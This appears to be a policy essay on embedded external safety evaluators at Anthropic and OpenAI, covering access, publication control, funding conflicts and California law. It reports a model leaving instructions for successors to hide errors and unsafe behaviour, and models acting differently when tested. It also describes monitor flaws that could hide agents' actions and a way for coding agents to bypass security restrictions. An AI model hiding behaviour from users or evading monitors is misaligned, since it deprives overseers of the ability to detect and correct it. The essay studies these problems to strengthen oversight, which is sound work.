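On September 12, Dario Amodei published his essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He wrote there that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

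Amodei's reason sets a demanding standard. An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model from outside the company, but someone has to watch staff at work to find out whether they follow the company's rules.

On September 18, Anthropic gave the first of these jobs to the consulting company Accenture, which put Faculty, its AI unit, in charge. Over five years, the two companies expect to spend $1 billion or more each on work of this kind. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised that embedded evaluators would see models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. It listed more conventional tasks for Accenture: red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture could do all of these without learning whether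 Anthropic keeps its commitments. Anthropic said many details were still unsettled.

The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. By mid-October, Anthropic had also granted employee-level access to a team of six from METR. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from people who sell security services, including Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs. Krell said that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He also said that in his experience, two auditors in a large organisation do find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. A small team can therefore find problems without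 being able to show that the areas it didn't examine are sound.

METR may struggle to send more people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it cannot hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

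### What each arrangement provides

OpenAI has described its four assessments in some detail, while Anthropic has mostly announced how much access evaluators get. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from both the companies' quoted announcements and the press coverage.

| Arrangement | Question examined | Length and team | Models and records | Staff and internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
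| Accenture at Anthropic | How models behave, whether they are aligned and whether safeguards hold | — | Comparable to an employee's access | Direct conversations with employees |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's AI | Six people | Employee-level access | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, reasoning and rewards from reinforcement learning, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI selects; no Slack |
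| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | — | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | No Slack |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves; no Slack |
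| Goodfire at OpenAI | What models' internals reveal during training | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; no Slack |

Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from July 21 to August 11. Reuters reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that the devices OpenAI issued them never left the premises. They could still read internal code, and they found a flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex programming agents to get around security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

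The evaluators evidently found serious problems despite strict supervision. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this, which an evaluator who stayed at the company could do.

### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo is looking for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on its successors. OpenAI has reason to worry about this because it recently found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

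Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Such tests show how a model behaves but not what its developer rewarded during training. Apollo has also called for outsiders to assess training runs. The pilot gives it a chance to do so, and it will assess four claims.

**Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo would need to know which behaviour earned rewards. It could then look for cases where a model scored well by deceiving people or evading oversight, and check whether such behaviour became more common from one checkpoint to the next. The agreed access suits this task well because Apollo will get rewards and the available reasoning from reinforcement learning, and can query checkpoints. The records of interventions should show what OpenAI did when something went wrong. *How we measure alignment*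 explains that OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. Apollo could compare those decisions with the transcripts.

But the claim is about all of training, and the agreement covers only specified models and periods. If OpenAI chooses the data, Apollo can say only that it found no bad incentive in what it saw. To say more than that, it would need a complete list of training tasks so that it could draw its own sample. To prove that a particular reward caused a behaviour, Apollo would also want to repeat part of the training without that reward. The terms reported by UA.News mention queries to checkpoints but not further training.

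**Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.** Apollo can do much of this work itself, because OpenAI has promised it unreleased models and the tools and computing power for independent tests. Showing that the tests are strong is harder. A test that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught a subversive model, so Apollo should also try its tests on models deliberately made subversive.

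Apollo must also check whether the models recognise the tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), on which Apollo collaborated, reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models. The two organisations' joint research also showed that models may act differently when they know they are being tested.

That doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI has since studied models that often "metagame", or reason about how someone is assessing them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models, but less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

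The agreed access gives the least support to the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI's list includes monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but the monitors may have missed a successful attempt. Apollo would also need a random sample of unflagged activity and an estimate of how much activity no monitor had checked. The list mentions neither, though it covers only the first of two stages and could grow.

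Employees are another source of evidence. An evaluator who can't read Slack or freely approach staff would be less likely to hear about something like the agents' improvised message board, which some OpenAI employees noticed in May.

**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** This is true only if models need written reasoning to carry out subversion and monitors can recognise that reasoning. Apollo could test the first condition by giving models difficult tasks without letting them write out their reasoning, and the second by running examples of subversive reasoning through OpenAI's monitors. It would also need to know whether training had penalised models for writing down bad plans. OpenAI's records, monitoring systems and computing power should make most of this possible.

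Even if Apollo confirms this claim, that will show only that someone could detect the reasoning. Nobody was checking the reasoning during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on them.

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and a second on the other three claims. Settling the fourth claim before the second and third would make sense, because test results and logs that show no problems are much weaker evidence if models can plan subversion without writing anything down.

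### The case for working on site

Jacob Charnock, the first author of the GovAI paper, also led the January taxonomy of access to models. The new paper is mostly about risks from companies' internal use of AI, which depend on permissions, monitoring and working habits as well as on the model. Charnock and colleagues define embedded access by comparing evaluators with particular employees, either those who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers. This is more precise than Altman's phrase, "employee-like access", because employees of a large company don't all see the same things.

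Their first argument is that on-site evaluation can be more secure than remote evaluation. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or insert a backdoor. On site, a company can make evaluators use its own devices in a supervised room, which makes it safer to show them more. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work this way, with lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems.

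Some problems are also very hard to find from outside. METR's researcher at Anthropic discovered in March that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify traffic from its internal agents, making the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A company could build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change all the time.

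Evaluators on site can also more easily follow up on surprises and test whether a fix works. After an incident, evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the necessary agreements can start investigating sooner.

Charnock and colleagues consider three objections:

- **Trade secrets.** Evaluators may overhear conversations or pick up know-how that nobody meant to share. Companies can escort them, log what they do, control what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they examined.
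- **Embarrassment and legal trouble.** Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because nobody can provide credible assurance without the possibility of finding something bad. But as long as assessments are voluntary, a company that refuses them avoids the risk altogether.
- **Time.** Companies must spend staff time on supporting evaluators, and the few qualified evaluation groups must take people off other work.

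The paper suggests that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some ways pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. This is plausible for an evaluator who works with one company. But METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a waiting period before changing jobs doesn't protect secrets when one organisation works with two competitors at once. METR would have to separate the teams that work with each company or rely on its rules about secrets.

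Better access also doesn't solve the problem of measurement. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote the paper, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less accurate as an evaluation widens from a model to a system to many agents working together, because more things can affect them. "It's a mess," she said. Embedded evaluators will see more of the situations that matter, but they have few established methods for estimating risk from what they see.

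### Seven design questions, and how OpenAI's pilots compare

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The table compares their recommendations with the terms of OpenAI's November agreements.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, at a minimum | Mainly alignment, with some work on monitoring; no announced question about agents' permissions |
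| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | Selected systems and records, and for Apollo and Transluce, staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| How long should they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | By agreement, with a second Transluce assessment intended for early 2027 |
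| What terms should apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of them in advance | Scope, access and safety arrangements agreed in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review happened, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | Two reports from Apollo; no public results from Transluce on internal-only models |
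| Where should they take serious concerns? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and eventually government if those fail | No route in the reported terms |

The paper covers monitoring, permissions and alignment because they are central to the risks of internal use, practical to assess soon and hard to examine without employee-like access. For monitoring, evaluators would check whether monitors cover agents' important actions and flag the harmful ones, and whether anyone responds. For permissions, they would try to get past the restrictions on agents. For alignment, they would test models throughout their life cycle and judge whether current methods will still work on more capable ones.

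Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay inside a company because its systems change quickly. A monitor that worked in March may miss half the agents by June if the company has adopted new software. If a company can't yet support continuous assessment, they would temporarily accept regular visits of flexible length, plus extra visits after incidents. After each report, the company would publish its plan for acting on the recommendations and later report on its progress.

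METR's October proposals start from the questions evaluators need to answer. Mother Jones describes METR's proposal for alignment assessment as an attempt to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wants the code used in training and the company's simulation tools, so evaluators can recreate the conditions in which a behaviour appeared. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR would investigate an incident by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

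METR and GovAI both judge an evaluator's access by what a comparable employee would have. GovAI says more about how long evaluators stay and whom they can alert, while METR says more about the experiments they should be able to run. An evaluator needs both, because permission to stay all year is of limited use without the training code, and even a very good experiment may change nothing if the evaluator can report it only to a manager whose launch it would delay.

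OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The agreed assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, the company's largest to date, which is a sensible choice if METR can examine only one. METR is allowed to set its own priorities and adapt its searches and experiments as it learns more, which few of the earlier reviewers could do. But it won't be able to tell whether a problem it finds also occurs in other runs. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitors, but they haven't yet settled its scope.

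Apollo's terms come close to GovAI's recommendation on refusals. OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, risks a security breach or exposes intellectual property, but not because the material is unfavourable. The exception for intellectual property could still cover a lot, since almost any useful record of how OpenAI trains a model has commercial value. An evaluator would need to see the reason for each refusal to know whether OpenAI was interpreting the exception fairly.

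### Critics of the pilots

Most of the critics welcome the pilots but deny that they fulfil Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks OpenAI chose four good evaluators and voluntarily allowed worthwhile investigations, but he writes that the access is "nothing like employee level". Apollo might partly agree. It has said that truly independent oversight needs employee-level access, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, though it calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

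One complaint is that the scopes are too narrow. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the METR collaboration "extremely narrow", though he considers all four reasonable as a first step. A narrow scope can help, since six people who spend four months on four claims may reach firmer conclusions than six who try to examine the whole company. But OpenAI agrees to the questions, so all four evaluators can miss a problem because it falls outside their scopes.

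The restrictions on talking to staff are harder to defend. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under those conditions, an employee who believes managers are ignoring a danger may well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, the safety researcher who complained about the lack of access to Slack, said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees "help you find your blind spots".

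OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. This helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it is little help to an employee who wants to report something without the company finding out.

Slack matters for a similar reason. Official documents record what a company decided, but messages can also show who objected, how seriously people took a warning and whether they later worked around a rule. Messages also contain gossip, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of them. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the things evaluators might see. OpenAI could let evaluators use its devices, on its premises, to search the channels where staff discuss safety tests and incidents, as it did with code in the summer.

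Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards this as an embedded evaluator's main job, and Amodei gave it as his reason for wanting such evaluators. The pilots mostly examine the models and the tools for controlling them, rather than the organisation's conduct. Transluce might conclude that OpenAI's alignment tests are excellent without learning whether anyone waited for the results before a launch. Apollo might find that training gave models no reason to subvert their developers without learning how OpenAI handled a request to skip a test.

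Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. They were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, and they argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope during his last week there. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have reason to resent the company, but they know better than most outsiders what it could have shown the auditors.

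Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI gave each evaluator different terms and kept the final say over much of what they investigate. Different terms are reasonable when the questions differ, but they make it harder for readers to notice that one evaluator received less than another, unless each publishes exactly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

### OpenAI's reply

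OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. The company said it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for key safety claims.

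OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, as Anthropic also said in September. But by November 16 OpenAI had detailed proposals from GovAI and METR to work from, and the AI Evaluator Forum had outlined minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. The lack of a standard is a reason to start with a pilot and expect mistakes, but it doesn't explain why evaluators can't read messages or talk freely to staff. Fear of leaks is a more likely explanation. According to Reuters, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Companies can reduce that risk with supervision and limits on what leaves the building, as OpenAI did in the summer.

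Transluce's planned second assessment will give some early evidence of whether access is deepening. It would last about eight weeks, cover more models and include deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI also intends to tell Transluce how the results of those tests affect its decisions to release models, which would let an outside evaluator check at least one part of the company's conduct.

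## Who pays the evaluators, and who decides what they publish?

Transluce and OpenAI only "intend" to carry out that second assessment and haven't settled the details. OpenAI could lose interest after reading the first report, and Transluce's staff will know that when they write it. A company can influence an outside evaluator by choosing it, paying it or controlling what it publishes, and even an honest evaluator may feel the pressure.

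### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic chose Accenture, and OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilots. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has the right to approve team members in many of the arrangements.

Some screening is reasonable, since these people may read the private reasoning of unreleased models. A company could fairly reject a rival's shareholder, for example. But "confidentiality" is a vaguer ground, and a company could use it to exclude someone who had once told the press too much. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many people the company rejected and on which grounds.

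The choice of evaluator probably matters more. Suppose ten competent evaluators differ only in how much evidence they need before they call a problem serious. A company that invites back the one it finds easiest to work with will tend to end up with a lenient one, without asking anyone to change a word. The other nine can see who is invited back, which gives them a reason to be lenient too. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

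They also accept poor terms to get it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting the conditions of an evaluation. The standard states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

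OpenAI doesn't seem to have sought lenient evaluators so far. METR helped write an unflattering report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI signed another agreement with METR in November. But the investigators admitted that their fear of discouraging other companies had influenced how they wrote the report. Such pressure would probably affect honest evaluators in this way.

### Where the money comes from

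Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said that it did this because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

NPR reports that Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in businesses. A damning report from its evaluators could therefore cost Accenture both the evaluation fee and some of that other business. The two companies' press releases didn't mention this potential conflict of interest.

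Accenture is a large consulting company with many clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small firm that only tests AI models. Still, the evaluators would be criticising their parent company's business partner. Accenture could reassure readers by stating whether anyone involved in selling Anthropic's products can see or comment on the evaluators' drafts.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. That is a lot for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, but much less than the $1 billion that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest over five years, or about $200 million a year each.

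Evaluators who refuse cash may still accept free computing power. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace. METR has disclosed that working with non-public models, and using companies' products without paying for all the computing power, gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with those companies.

Free computing power is easier to defend than a fee, because an evaluator can use it only to run models. But it can make the evaluator just as dependent on developers. An evaluator with a budget of $10 million a year that also uses $5 million worth of free computing power would have to spend half its budget on computing if developers began to charge for it. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy.

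Goodfire has a more unusual conflict. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Having refused that much money, Goodfire can't be desperate for OpenAI's favour. But OpenAI might make another offer, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work, and outsiders should probably treat it as technical help with safety rather than an independent check.

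Donors can have conflicts of interest too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, from the newsletter itbb, looks at SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk and consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and, according to the newsletter, is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its methods.

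This looks bad, but SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, and it publishes its methods, so readers can check them. Other donors might prefer the opposite bias. Someone who gives because they believe AI is dangerous may be disappointed by a report that finds little danger. An evaluator funded by donations should therefore disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies and try not to depend on any one donor.

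### The evaluators' open letter

In September 2026, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduced an earlier open letter in 2024. The letter made the more modest request that companies give legal and technical protection to people doing good-faith research on their models. It focused mainly on products that already had millions of users. An evaluator inside a company can lose more than a customer's account, because the company can withdraw the evaluator's access to unreleased models and to the staff who understand them.

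The demand for protection from retaliation soon seemed justified. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

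Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is right. The effect on the remaining staff may be similar either way, because people who aren't sure what they're allowed to tell an evaluator will say less. Protecting evaluators would do little to help them if the employees who talk to them had no protection.

### The negotiations over editorial control

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person.

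Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

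Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account, since a right to approve a report is editorial control. Newcomers may well misunderstand Anthropic's systems, which is a good reason to let the company comment on a draft but not to let it block one, since it could publish a correction alongside the report. Anthropic has chosen Faculty as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, and if Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic can also reject its reports.

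### What the written terms allow

Editorial control means deciding what a report says, while redaction means removing particular facts from a report someone else has written. The two can be hard to separate because the information companies most want to protect is sometimes what readers need to judge a risk. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

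The table compares four arrangements at OpenAI, as The Straits Times, Reuters, thezvi and Transluce describe them.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI may keep out of the public report | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's review of monitoring, July to August 2026 | Sensitive information, and all but a broad summary of a 61-page report | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
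| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Non-public information | They disclosed the redactions that mattered to their conclusions |
| Apollo Research's pilot | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce's pilot | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

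Readers can infer more from a report that mentions no redactions if the evaluators were free to disclose them. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in the monitoring review, so readers of that summary can't tell whether anything important is missing. If Apollo's report mentions no harmful redactions, readers will have better reason to believe there weren't any. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations, and the November terms are better in this respect.

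The restriction on publishing Transluce's findings about internal-only models is harder to justify. If a bad result persuaded OpenAI not to release a model, the model would remain internal and the public would never see the result, which could be among the most useful findings. The full report will at least go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

#### Review periods

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published in September, would give a company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This is sensible if attackers could exploit the problem. But if the finding is that managers skipped a test, there is nothing to patch, and a delay would mainly help the company prepare its reply. A contract could allow several weeks for security flaws and only a few days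 for everything else.

#### What employees say

Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule prevents one employee's mistake or guess from becoming a published finding. But when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what Apollo has heard. OpenAI may be able to work out who said it, especially since it selected the employees Apollo could interview. To protect a source, Apollo would have to look for documents first and ask OpenAI only if it found none.

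#### Disputes and cooling-off periods

Transluce will take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly if that doesn't resolve them. The committee has power over OpenAI, but it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, so the final decision rests with OpenAI's own governing bodies.

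OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosures of conflicts and for "cool off periods". Making evaluators wait before they join a rival protects secrets. If the wait also covered jobs at OpenAI, it could protect the evaluation too, because people who hope to work there soon may hesitate to criticise it. But the field is small, and a long wait might put off the few people who are qualified.

### A damaging finding with confidential evidence

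Meta-transparency is a convenient name for Apollo's right to explain what it was unable to show. Suppose Apollo finds that some training tasks rewarded a model for switching off a monitor. It counts 300 such tasks in a random sample of 10,000, and an employee mentions that the team has known for months. The terms might then work as follows:

1. Apollo drafts a report that states its conclusion, the count and what the employee said. OpenAI can't demand the removal of the conclusion simply because it is unfavourable.
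2. OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the tasks, the scoring code and the count because they reveal how it trains models. Apollo removes them and warns that readers can no longer judge the scale of the problem.
3. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the employee's remark. OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no document that establishes the same fact. It reports that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about when staff knew of the problem.

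Readers would learn that the problem exists and that important evidence is missing, which is much better than leaving both out. But they couldn't tell whether the problem affected 3% of training tasks or 0.03%. If OpenAI called it minor, Apollo couldn't cite the number in reply, and the public would have to decide which organisation to believe. OpenAI and Apollo might also argue about the last sentence of the report, because even a vague description of the employee's remark reveals some of it.

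The parties could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance to publish quantities in broad bands, such as below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. Rivals would learn very little from a band about how OpenAI trains its models, but readers could still see that a finding of 300 tasks in 10,000 is serious. A second evaluator could also examine the confidential evidence and publish only whether it agreed with Apollo.

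### Why companies want control

The companies' fear of leaks to rivals is reasonable, particularly as METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One of Reuters' sources said the parties discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Having employees watch would protect secrets but make it difficult for evaluators to interview an employee in private. If the ban on working inside two companies applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Applying it only to individuals would be less restrictive, but colleagues could still exchange information.

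Publication also can't be undone, whereas a company can restore a redacted passage later if it proves harmless. Evaluators need to keep some things secret too, such as their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation should protect the privacy of both the model's owner and the evaluator.

These are good reasons to protect technical details, but much weaker reasons to control an evaluator's conclusions. Both companies hope for enormous valuations in possible share sales, so a harsh finding could cost them money even if it revealed no secrets. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, makes a useful distinction in *We are committed to transparency*. It protects confidential information and may delay publication to prevent clear safety harms, such as disclosing an unpatched vulnerability. But it won't withhold findings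 to spare a company competitive harm, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, similarly recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. Under that default, an evaluator could publish a fact unless the company justified redacting it.

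### Ways to make evaluators less dependent

Several developers could pay into a fund that someone else distributes. If five companies contributed equally and one left over a report it disliked, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, whereas an evaluator paid only by that company would lose all its income. But the five companies would still share an interest in cheap and lenient evaluations, and could pressure the fund together. Government money avoids that problem, but a government that wants the industry to grow quickly may not welcome bad news either. CNBC reports that Donald Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to impede the industry's growth.

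An evaluator can take a smaller step alone by capping its income from developers. FAR.AI limits its revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its total, so it would keep at least 90% of its income if it lost them all. A cap works only for an organisation with other sources of money, and it may not cover free access to models.

**Assignment by a third party.** Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Pooled funding doesn't remove that worry if the company can still choose who gets the money. If an independent body assigned evaluators, their next job would no longer depend on pleasing the last company. That body would need to know which evaluators were competent, and it would have few to choose from. Companies would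 need a way to reject genuine security risks, so the body could let them refuse a candidate if they gave a written reason.

Replacing an evaluator every few years would weaken friendships with the company's staff. It would also encourage careful work, since a successor might find whatever the first evaluator missed. But new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems well enough to find flaws like the one METR's researcher found at Anthropic, and each replacement adds another person who knows the company's secrets. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more of the team's knowledge, though more of the friendships would also remain.

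In June 2025 Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed that governments license "independent verification organizations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. OpenAI and Anthropic have supported California's new laws on such organisations.

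A licence can show that an evaluator is competent, but a competent evaluator may still want to please its client. If companies can choose among licensed evaluators, the lenient ones may get most of the work. Licensing therefore needs either a third party to assign evaluators or a regulator willing to take licences away. Strict requirements could also exclude small nonprofits, which have done much of the public work so far.

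AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest, and Transluce has promised to use it in its final report. The standard lets readers take conflicts into account, though it doesn't remove them, and it needs no new fund, regulator or law. Accenture could answer the same questions about its work at Anthropic, including how it keeps that work separate from the commercial partnership.

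## What does the law require companies to show, and whom does it protect?

An AI company can refuse an evaluator's terms but not a legal requirement. Even so, the laws now in force give outsiders less access to a company than the best voluntary arrangements do. Most require the company to describe its own precautions to the public or a regulator. Only newer laws and bills involve independent auditors.

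### What companies must publish

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, how they make sure that staff carry out the policy, and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

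SB 53 therefore covers the organisation as well as its models, but it sets no standard for how good the precautions must be. For example, a company's framework must explain its approach to using outside assessors, but the company doesn't have to hire any.

When a large developer makes a new model available to others, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, as half the researchers interviewed about automated AI research expected, it does not have to publish a report on that model.

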